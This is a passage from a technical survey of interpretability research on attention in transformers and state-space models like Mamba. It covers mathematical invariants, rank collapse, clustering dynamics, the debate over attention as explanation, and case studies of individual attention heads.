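Unlike the other methods, attention knockout didn't transfer to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block information passing from one token to another by setting a single attention weight to zero. In Mamba, a convolution and a nonlinear function blend neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't cleanly remove one token's effect on another. Instead they replaced a token's input to the mixing step with an average value, in ten layers at a time, which blocked its influence on every later token. On 700 facts, blocking the words outside the subject in the early-middle layers cut the probability of the correct answer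 by up to half. The information flow looked similar to a transformer's, but the experiment couldn't isolate what information the final position receives.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues later adapted knockout to Mamba and Mamba-2 in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). Some of the patterns they found appeared in every model they examined, while others differed between Mamba and transformers.

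Mamba and transformers thus seem to solve these tasks in similar ways, which favours the fourth view. Methods that intervene on the mixing itself needed the most work. If anything, replacing attention made the mixing harder to study on these tasks, partly because researchers designed the tools for transformers and partly because of Mamba's convolution, which state-space models don't require.

### Steering through activation subspaces

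In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call state-space models "a more opaque architecture" because they lack the explicit neurons that researchers study in transformers. The team used Mamba's hidden attention tables to find internal components it could adjust.

1. They average a layer's tables into one importance weight per token and use these weights to add up the layer's states. They call the components of the result activation subspaces.
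2. They pick a layer where a measure of how the model uses its parameters rises sharply. In the smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, this is layer 20.
3. They select the components that vary most from text to text and keep those whose removal harms next-token prediction.
4. They multiply the selected components by 5 or 2 while the model runs.

Performance improved by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. Mohan and colleagues tuned the procedure once per model on general text, not for each benchmark.

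The gain is useful, but the procedure selected 668 of 768 components (87%) in the smallest Mamba, so it hardly narrows down where the computation takes place. The improvement in performance also doesn't show what the components represent. Mohan and colleagues also removed components they linked to factual knowledge. This increased Mamba's prediction error on all nine kinds of fact they tested, by 46% to 475%, but reduced a transformer's error on seven of the nine. They infer that Mamba concentrates facts in fewer components, but the method may have missed the components that the transformer uses.

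### Whether a fixed-size state is easier to bound

The best argument against the fourth view is that a state-space model has to fit the past into a state of fixed size. In each layer of the smallest Mamba, the state holds 24,576 numbers, 16 for each of 1,536 channels. GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, stores a key and a value for every token, which together take 1,536 numbers per layer. Mamba's state is as large as GPT-2's record of 16 tokens. Apart from the few tokens that the convolution can reach, earlier text can affect a layer's mixing only through this state.

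Dao and Gu prove that, as a consequence, any rectangular block of the table of pairwise weights that lies on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. In a 1,024-token text, for example, the block that connects the second half to the first has 262,144 entries. If the state holds 16 numbers, at most 16,128 free numbers determine all of those entries. This limit holds for every text and every setting of the model's weights. Lee found that the attention scores for a single text compress well, but measured this only on sample passages, and softmax can raise the rank of the final pattern.

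The theorem guarantees a shorter table for each text, but that table still changes with the text. The kernel of a time-invariant layer, by contrast, is one summary for all texts.

A small state can make such a summary possible. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers in the 1990s extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, so it applies to inputs of any length. Nobody in the Mamba studies described here extracted anything comparable from a language model, and Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

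*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) makes the bolder claim that the spectral radius of A_t alone predicts how much a state-space model can remember and how well it reasons. In Mamba, the spectral radius is the largest decay factor in the state. After 100 tokens, at most 13% of a signal remains in the state if the radius stays at 0.98, and at most 0.003% if it stays at 0.9. Bonetto uses the radius to derive an upper limit on the length of the model's memory, and reports that accuracy falls sharply once the radius drops below about 0.9.

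For a layer with fixed decay, the spectral radius is a property of the trained weights. In Mamba it changes at every token because the step size does, so one must recompute it for each text. The upper limit it sets on memory is also very loose. Bonetto calculates a maximum of about 1.17 million tokens, but the memory he observes lasts no more than about 1,000. He attributes the gap to later inputs, which overwrite the state even when the decay is slow. The spectral radius still gives a real bound on how long information can survive, which softmax attention lacks because it can reach any earlier token at full strength. But it doesn't show which information the model stores or how the model uses it.

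### What a compressed state hides

A fixed-size state also makes it harder to trace an output to its source. In the layer with A = 0.5, the inputs 4, 0, 2 produce a final state of 3, but so do 0, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 3. From then on, the layer behaves identically in all three cases, and nobody can tell from the state which token mattered. An attention map, by contrast, shows how much weight each token receives.

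The loss is less serious when the whole text is available. The unrolled table then splits the state exactly into contributions from each token, which are 1, 0 and 2 in the first case and 0, 1 and 2 in the second. *LaTIM* (2025) applies approximate and exact versions of this kind of decomposition to Mamba language models on copying, translation and retrieval tasks. Like attention maps, the resulting tables are limited because each describes only one text.

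The compression matters more for what the model can do. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) found that a 130-million-parameter Mamba performs poorly when the information it needs is densely packed or widely scattered, regardless of text length. *LaTIM* suggests that Mamba's failures to recall details from long texts may arise because it attends to few of the relevant tokens and its focus on them fades. Poli and colleagues point out that attention can carry information between any two positions without loss.

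This complicates the case for the fixed-size state. The fixed size makes Mamba easier to bound, but it also prevents Mamba from doing some of what attention does. When Mamba has lost a detail, there is no use of that detail to explain. A shorter description of Mamba would therefore be evidence that attention is harder to interpret only on tasks that both models perform equally well.

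## Which mathematical summaries of attention exist and what they leave out

Zhang conjectures that no small set of invariants describes what all the attention tables in a transformer do together. Mathematicians have since produced several short and exact descriptions of attention. Whether these refute the conjecture depends on which changes leave the quantities they use unchanged.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

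The products W_QK and W_OV stay the same when one changes a network's weights without changing what it computes. However, describing these products takes almost as many numbers as describing the weights themselves.

Other invariants hold for every attention layer, whatever its weights. The simplest is that each row of an attention pattern adds up to one. Such relations, like the equations for Plücker coordinates in Zhang's Grassmann layer, can't describe what training has produced.

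The tensor-lifting argument concerns quantities that can be computed from a particular trained model, stay fixed when the text changes, and predict what the model does. The kernel of a time-invariant state-space layer meets all three conditions. The eigenvalue test for copying is a weaker example because, although it reduces a head's OV circuit to a single number, it has exceptions.

### What all attention layers without softmax have in common

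Alexandr and colleagues found relations that hold for every layer of a simplified kind, called lightning self-attention, which uses the raw attention scores as weights. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the t token vectors, each with d numbers. Let V be the value matrix and A the product of the key and query matrices. The layer's output is then VX(XᵀAX), and its output for token j is

Σ_n (x_nᵀ A x_j) V x_n.

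Every term uses token n twice, once in the score and once as the value, and token j once. The output is therefore a sum of products of three input numbers, but many such products never appear in it. With ten tokens of two numbers each, the 20 input numbers form 1,540 different products of three.

| Where the three numbers come from | Products | Can they occur? |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 40 | Yes |
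| Two tokens | 540 | Yes |
| Three different tokens | 960 | No |

Only 580 of the 1,540 products can occur. The share shrinks as the text grows, to about 0.45% for 1,000 tokens.

The coefficients of those 580 products aren't free either. The layer treats every pair of positions in the same way, so the same coefficients keep recurring. For one coordinate of the output, six numbers determine all 580. They describe how an attended token (x, y) affects the token (p, q) that attends to it. Suppose the value matrix reads x + 2y from the attended token, and the score is (3x + y)p + (x + 4y)q. The attended token then contributes

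(x + 2y)(3x + y)p + (x + 2y)(x + 4y)q = (3x² + 7xy + 2y²)p + (x² + 6xy + 8y²)q.

Both brackets on the right contain the factor x + 2y, because what a head copies from a token doesn't depend on which token is attending. Two expressions ax² + bxy + cy² and a′x² + b′xy + c′y² can share a factor only if

(ac′ − a′c)² = (ab′ − a′b)(bc′ − b′c).

Here both sides equal 484. If the last coefficient were 9 instead of 8, the left side would be 625 and the right side 561, so no choice of weights could produce that layer.

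The length of the queries and keys also limits the remaining factors. If queries and keys had only one number each, the factors 3x + y and x + 4y would have to be multiples of each other. In general, these factors span at most as many dimensions as a query has. In a softmax-free version of a GPT-2 head, 768 factors would have to lie in a space of 64 dimensions. Alexandr and colleagues prove that, for texts of at least two tokens, the shared factor and this rank limit completely characterise one coordinate of the output.

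That short verbal description of what all such layers have in common becomes much longer when written as equations. After removing repeated coefficients, Alexandr and colleagues needed five equations for vectors of two numbers and 120 for vectors of three. In one case with vectors of four numbers, computing the full set was infeasible.

If a table of coefficients violates the equations, no layer of this kind could have produced it, which may be useful for comparing or verifying models. The equations don't show which of the possible layers training has produced. They also don't extend to ordinary attention, because softmax makes the output non-polynomial. Alexandr and colleagues list masking, multiple heads and depth as open problems. Each head has its own shared factor, so the sum of two heads generally has none. The polynomial's degree triples with each added layer, from 3 for one layer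 to 531,441 for twelve.

### What depth does to pure attention

In *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that depth brings its own regularity to pure attention, which has no MLP layers and none of the skip connections that create the residual stream. They measured how far the token vectors are from all being identical. Their paper is unrelated to alphaXiv's replication of Zhang's experiments, which has the same title.

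Each layer turns a distance of r into at most c × r³, where c depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. If c is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The cube arises because similar tokens have similar queries, keys and values, and these three small differences multiply. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank 1.

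The guarantee holds only for small weights or similar tokens. If the distance starts at 2 and c is 1, the upper limit rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't show that collapse will occur. In experiments, Dong and colleagues still saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range.

A deep network of this kind would be easy to summarize accurately but useless, because it gives every token nearly the same vector. Skip connections can prevent this collapse by carrying each token's old vector forward. Dong and colleagues showed that, with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights preserve the original distance at any depth. When they removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the token vectors quickly became alike in all three.

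The result may still help to shorten the path expansion of a real transformer. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points in a set, then tested random samples of paths grouped by the number of heads they pass through. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. If the same held for GPT-2 small, the 9,649 paths through at most two heads could approximate all 23 trillion. But the tested models had six layers with two or three heads per layer, and the attention patterns along even a short path depend on the computations in all earlier layers.

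Language models usually let tokens attend only to earlier positions, a case the original proof doesn't cover. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that pure attention still collapses in this case. The guaranteed rate depends on the smallest attention weight and on how many layers information needs to travel from the first token to every other. If the smallest weight is 0.1 and every token can attend to the first one, the upper bound on the distance shrinks by 10% per layer. If each token in a 1,000-token text can attend only to the 100 before it, information needs ten layers, and the bound shrinks by about one part in 100 billion per layer.

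Researchers disagree about whether layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector, affects rank collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role. Wu and colleagues refuted this by constructing value matrices for which attention with normalisation can settle into states of any rank. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that normalisation leaves the rank unchanged and that skip connections generally prevent collapse even without MLP layers.

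Exact rank is a poor measure of collapse, though. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.000001) are nearly identical, but the matrix they form has rank 2. Cirrincione's theorem about skip connections applies only to inputs with less than full rank, and a randomly chosen input has full rank with probability 1. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect tokens in a real network to stay apart.

Collapse also occurs in state-space models. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to them, using the same kind of shared formula that links Mamba to attention. Both kinds of model collapse without skip connections, but if the skip connection is suitably weighted and the tokens start far enough apart, the differences between tokens stay above a calculable lower bound. This fits the view that attention's difficulties are common to token mixing in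 general.

Rank is also a poor guide to how well a network performs. In *Force without transmission*, an October 2026 study of trained networks with 9 to 11 million parameters, weakening the skip connection caused rank collapse. Restoring the connection brought the rank back, but the networks' prediction error didn't return to the level of a healthy network.

### Tokens as particles

Other results describe how token vectors change from layer to layer. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles moving on a sphere, with depth as time. The sphere represents layer normalisation, which keeps every vector at the same length. At each moment, a particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, and attention sets the weights.

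In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, and a number β multiplies all the scores. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews a theorem for this case. In three or more dimensions, the particles converge to a single point from almost every starting position, for any β.

The tokens may take a long time to merge. Two tokens at right angles have a score of β with themselves and 0 with each other, so each puts a weight of 1/(e^β + 1) on the other. That weight is 0.27 when β is 1 and 0.0067 when β is 5, so they approach each other about 40 times more slowly at the higher β. Larger groups of tokens can form several clusters that persist for a long time before merging. Rigollet shows something similar in a trained model, a 48-layer version of ALBERT, where token vectors point in increasingly similar directions with depth. ALBERT uses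 the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes, but most language models don't.

With other value matrices, the particles can end up in different arrangements. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) linked the type of arrangement to the matrix's eigenvalues. These eigenvalues come close to the small set of invariants that Zhang thinks attention lacks, because a value matrix for vectors of 768 numbers has at most 768 different eigenvalues, and they don't change with the text.

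The eigenvalues of the value matrix looked especially promising for models that process text from left to right. The first token attends only to itself, so repeated multiplication by the value matrix turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that, if the eigenvalues are positive and all different, every later token almost always ends up pointing in that direction or exactly opposite to it.

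Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved the conjecture in November with an example readers can check by hand. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, so the first token settles at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Suppose it is at (1, 0) and the second token is at (−0.8, 0.6). The attention score between two tokens is (25/9) ln 2 times the product of their second coordinates.

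1. The second token's score is 0 with the first token and ln 2 with itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 1/3 and 2/3.
2. The values of the two tokens are (8, 0) and (−6.4, 1.8).
3. The weighted sum is (−1.6, 1.2), which is exactly twice (−0.8, 0.6).

Attention therefore pushes the second token in the direction it already points, so it stays where it is. Yi proved that tokens starting nearby move to the same place, and in a simulation, about 38% of random starting positions led to positions of this kind. With three tokens, three stable clusters can lie at least 90 degrees apart. The location and number of clusters therefore depend on the query and key matrices as well as the value matrix's eigenvalues.

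Yi derived an exact law for one family of models with two tokens in two dimensions. Two numbers from the value matrix and two from the score matrix determine every possible resting place of the tokens and whether it is stable. The law summarizes behavior across inputs, but only for a very small model.

The theory mostly omits several parts of full transformers. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) notes that MLP layers are still largely absent from this line of work. The basic model also has only one attention head and uses the same weights at every depth. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) points out that even in the simplified theory, the clustering pattern depends on where the tokens start and how long they have been moving. Many of the theorems describe the state after unlimited depth, but GPT-2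 small has only 12 layers, and its tokens must still differ enough at the end to predict different next words.

### Attention as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An attention pattern can define one because the numbers in each row are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the opening example, the chain would move from "sat" to "cat" with probability 0.768.

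The usual summary of a Markov chain is the share of time the walker spends in each state in the long run. In a model that reads from left to right, the walker always ends up at the first token, whatever the text or the weights, because that token attends only to itself and softmax gives the walker at least a small chance of jumping there from any other token. When tokens can attend in both directions, the long-run shares vary, but they rank the tokens of only one text.

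A chain that matches the real network would also need a different table for each layer, as in attention rollout. Like rollout, it would leave out what the heads copy.

The Markov reading works better in a network designed for it. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, Zhang and von Delft (2025) trained a small classifier on simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8 × 8 grid to identify which of nine combinations of temperature and electron density each snapshot came from. They placed two single-head attention layers one directly after the other, without normalisation, and moved the MLP layer to the end.

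Without an MLP layer between the two attention layers, the only nonlinear step there is the calculation of the attention weights, and Zhang and von Delft interpret the two layers together as an effective Markov process. The classifier performed almost as well as a similar-sized one with an MLP layer after each attention layer. They suggest this may be because the physical system suits such a description. The attention weights still change with every snapshot, so the process has no fixed table of transition probabilities.

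### Sensitivity and learning coefficients

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. It is an attractive summary because it is a single number that applies to all inputs. But an attention head has no such bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. One example is a head with three single-number tokens, 0, L and −L, and matrices that all leave them unchanged. A small change in the token at 0 changes that token's output by (1 + 2L²)/3 times as much. That factor is 67 when L is 10 and about 6,700 when L is 100.

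Normalisation limits the size of the inputs, which makes a finite bound possible, but the bounds for successive layers multiply. If each of 12 layers can magnify a change by at most 10, the simplest bound for the whole stack is a factor of a trillion, even if no real text comes close to it. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of MLP layers can also be NP-hard, even for shallow networks, as Dong and colleagues note. Even a tight bound would limit only how far an output can move, and a head that copies "cat" can be as sensitive as one that turns "cat" into "dog".

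The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It measures how precisely a model's weights must be set for it to perform well. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error is w². To keep the error below 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero. If the error is w⁴ instead, w only has to be within 0.1 of zero. The width of the acceptable range is proportional to the permitted error raised to the power 1/2 in the first model and 1/4 in the second. These exponents are the learning coefficients, so the model that needs less precision has the lower coefficient.

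To obtain a learning coefficient for one attention head, a researcher varies only that head's weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. GPT-2 small would then have 144 coefficients, one per head, that don't change from text to text. They do depend on the data used to measure the error, and they describe how complicated a head is, not what it does. If one swapped the words "cat" and "dog" throughout the data and the model, every coefficient would stay the same, but the heads would respond to different words. Learning coefficients may still help researchers find heads that deserve study or detect when a head changes during training.

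### A proposed summary that failed

Teo and Nguyen claimed in 2024 that training leads attention to perform kernel principal component analysis, a well-understood statistical method. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The kernel version first maps the points into a larger space, which lets it detect curved patterns. On this account, the keys are the points, and a head's output gives a query's position along the main directions. The claim requires the value vectors to converge during training to particular quantities that can be calculated from the keys.

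If this were true, the keys would determine the values, so the value matrix would need no separate explanation. Every head would also carry out the same known procedure.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, tested the claim on ten trained image models, using 100 images and every head in every layer. They calculated the value vectors the theory predicts and compared them with the real ones. None of the 114,000 comparisons matched, even approximately. They then paired the columns of the predicted and real matrices to make them as similar as possible. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the highest similarity for any model was 0.32, and choosing the best pairing would produce some similarity even between unrelated matrices.

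The original evidence also had other explanations. Teo and Nguyen had shown that the difference between the queries and their reconstruction from the main directions fell during training. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that it fell mainly because the heads' outputs became smaller, though these remained far larger than the mapped queries they were supposed to reconstruct. Teo and Nguyen had also reported eigenvalues averaging about 40, whereas the averages in the reproduction were below 0.0001. This comparison is less certain because Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to rescale some of the data to make the calculation stable, which changes the eigenvalues. They report similarly low agreement between real and predicted value vectors in language models.

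The structure of attention also gives a reason to doubt the claim. In a model's first layer, the value matrix transforms each token separately, so adding a word to a text leaves the values of the other words unchanged. But the main directions of the keys depend on all the words together, so they generally do change. Training therefore can't make a fixed value matrix match the predicted values exactly on every text. Sarıtaş and Yıldız leave open whether some other projection describes what attention does.

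## What attention maps and head-by-head studies have shown

No known formula summarises what attention does in a trained transformer, so most researchers have studied it by observation. They began with attention maps of single texts, then catalogued what individual heads do, and now check how heads behave across broad samples of text.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Papers on language models often presented attention weights as a sign of which words led to a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if it is right, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction.

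Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, not transformers. Each network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention step averaged these vectors to make the prediction. For one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that favoured "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

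They found such alternatives for many texts. Attention also agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. On IMDb film reviews, its average correlation with a measure of how strongly the output responds to each word was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation rose to about 0.65 when a simpler network, which processes each word separately, replaced the recurrent one.

That difference suggests that the cause is the recurrent network, which mixes information from different words before the attention step. The vector for "was" may therefore already contain the negative tone of "waste". If each of the two vectors would by itself produce a raw score of −4.6, which the model converts to 0.01, then any split of attention between them gives exactly the same prediction. Transformers have the same problem after their first layer.

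Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. The alternatives therefore didn't show that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

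They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On two news-sorting tasks, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, by less than 0.01, so those tasks can't settle the question either way. For the remaining tasks, they trained adversarial models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. Then they fed various sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. If the adversary's weights were as meaningful as the original's, they should have helped the simple model just as much.

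| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original's, except on the anaemia records, where the two sets of weights were closer. The original attention had therefore learned something about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter could train adversaries that matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention. They concluded that attention may give a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a reader, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account of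 how the model reached its output.

### What later work found in transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) noted that the dispute had mostly concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism. Theory hasn't settled the dispute for transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argued that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong and that one can isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output.

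An attention map can correctly show what kind of input position matters to a model but be wrong about which individual positions matter most. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, where each input position holds a numbered coefficient. The heads attended mostly to prime-numbered positions, especially 11 and 13. The researchers then replaced the model's internal vectors one position at a time and measured the effect on the output. Prime positions did matter most, but the largest effect came from position 31, which received almost no attention, and position 11 wasn't among the top ten.

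Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which increased the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. This brought no significant improvement in GPT-2 or a small Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances roughly cancelled losses at longer ones. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't drive it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it raised scores equally in all heads and could have missed the effect of a few heads whose attention matters a great deal. They also verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back.

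Attention fades more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B than in the Llama model, so if attention matters, OPT-1.3B should recall distant text better. It did when the models had to recall a name from 80 tokens earlier, succeeding in 84% of trials while the Llama model succeeded in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this result as the opposite of what one would expect if attention mattered, so their other main argument fails.

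Attention is more informative when one knows which heads to read. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to predict how much a model's answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. In one example, a language model reads a report on an American football game and gives the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the lengths of his three field goals, while others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads hides this difference, and for some models the average is a poor predictor of how the answer would change.

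Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned one coefficient for each head. They took 2,000 examples, blocked random parts of each prompt 32 times, and adjusted the coefficients until the weighted attention predicted the effects. On new prompts, the weighted attention was about as accurate as methods that run many such tests for every prompt. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand. This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence, although finding it required direct tests of influence.

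*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, October 2026) showed that an average over heads can also be informative for a broader question. The method multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head copies, then averages over all heads and later positions to get one number per token. Across 67 models, each model's ranking of the tokens in a text had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. In a small Qwen model, the ranking also had a correlation of 0.635 with how sensitive the predictions actually were to each token.

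However, this average reflects the text more than the model. Influence rankings from Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention, agreed with it about as well as a transformer's did. Maiorca and colleagues partly explain this agreement. They prove that two models with similar predictions must have similar influence rankings if both respond smoothly to small changes and meet some conditions on how influence depends on distance. The average can therefore show which words matter to most language models, but not how any of them works.

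Adding up the attention by head gives nearly the reverse, a profile that is specific to the model and barely changes with the text. In the Qwen model, the profile has 336 numbers, one per head, and the profile for a single document typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the average profile for the other documents. This is close to the kind of invariant that Zhang thinks attention lacks, but it gives only the size of each head's contribution. Although stable across texts, the profile was also a poor predictor of how much stored text each head could discard. A profile computed while the model repeated a text predicted this much better.

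### Early catalogues of heads

During the dispute over attention as explanation, other researchers studied what individual heads do. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT's 144 heads. It treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and compared the head's accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best such rule. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. No head did well across grammatical relations in general, with the best scoring 34.5% overall, against 26.3% for the rule. A trained classifier that combined all the maps with information about the words reached 77%.

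Clark and colleagues also found that more than half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages of text. They found that changes in this attention had little effect on the output, and they suggest that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply. The direct-object head, for instance, mostly attends to the marker from words that aren't nouns. A high attention weight may therefore mean that a head is contributing little to the output.

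*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the 48 heads that read the source text in a translation model. It identified heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and a head that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. The researchers then trained the model to switch off as many heads as it could. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, after switching off 38 heads. Heads with recognisable roles tended to be switched off last.

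The result suggests that translation depends mainly on a few specialised heads. But the remaining heads continued to train as others were removed, so they could have taken over some of the lost functions. Voita and colleagues also found that some heads had several roles. Both catalogues scored heads on roles the researchers already had in mind, which can confirm that a head has a role but can't rule out others.

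### From one sentence to many texts

Early visualisation tools drew the attention maps for one sentence at a time. They helped researchers notice heads that detect acronyms or link pronouns to stereotypically male or female roles. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such a map doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the information a head moves. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* how these limits led researchers to remove heads and measure the effects. Removing a head can show that it matters, but researchers still have to work out what it does.

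Later tools gathered examples from many texts. Some retrieved passages similar to one the user chose, and another plotted queries and keys from many passages in a shared space. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, which combines several such views. It shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text, plots the head's queries, keys and outputs, and lists the features that contribute most to a particular attention score. The researchers used it to examine four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

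### A head that matches rhymes

Ordinary induction heads match repeated tokens, but one head in the middle layers of Haiku matches sounds. In a poem where a line ends in "dream", this head attends from the end of a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

One pair of features contributes more to this attention score than any other. The feature at "gleam" represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the feature at the earlier position represents a line break after an "ee" sound. When the head attends to the line break, its OV circuit copies the break, which makes the model more likely to end the new line after the rhyme. The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its matching rule.

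This was the most complete explanation of the four, covering every step from the matching features to the effect on the next token. However, Luger and colleagues illustrate it with a strong example and don't report how often it holds. Similar heads match words with their translations, a word with its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual score for finding induction heads is based only on repeated tokens, so it can miss all of these heads.

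### A line-width head with three jobs

The line-width head in an early layer of Haiku is polysemantic. It attends between line breaks, between the two pieces of a year, and between the pieces of a long word.

Luger and colleagues tested whether these were three distinct jobs or three examples of one, such as linking pieces of text that belong together. They collected the cases in which the head had the largest outputs and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation. The three kinds of case formed separate clusters in every plot, so the head probably does three distinct jobs. The plots don't prove this, because the directions of greatest variation aren't necessarily those that determine the attention scores.

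Even a single job was hard to describe exactly. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and both the attention patterns and the features suggested that the head links the two pieces in all of them. But when the researchers put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, so that description was wrong for the last 13 years.

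This small error matters for analytic traceability, which requires a description to hold on all inputs. The researchers found it because they could test every year. Nobody can test every long word or every pair of lines, so similar exceptions in the head's other two jobs could easily go unnoticed.

### A head that selects answers

Another middle-layer head was known to help answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. Yet none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Unlike the line-width head, which had unrelated functions, this head seemed to have a single function much broader than the task suggested.

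On varied text, the head's OV circuit always copied something from the attended position. Its QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use that content. Luger and colleagues saw this in multiple-choice questions, code that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. But each case involved different features, so it was unclear whether the head has one job or many similar ones.

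Plotting the queries, keys and outputs showed only one continuous cloud of points, so the researchers examined how the head's key matrix transforms the feature for "correct answer". Several other features for relevant content pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix turned them into similar keys. For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into a + b turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 1, even though they are at right angles. The query side showed the same pattern. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely connected to a year were all about years.

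This evidence favours a single job, which is the researchers' best guess, but they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't state the job precisely enough to test it. "Relevant content" could describe almost anything a head attends to. A useful description would have to let readers predict which content the head will select in a new text, and nobody has yet written one.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

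The last head was also in the middle layers. It attended mostly between places, people and teams, but the obvious associations didn't explain which pairs it linked. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. It attended from "Madrid" to Lionel Messi, but not to Luka Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

These examples suggested that the head directs attention away from things that belong together. Luger and colleagues tested the idea with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other.

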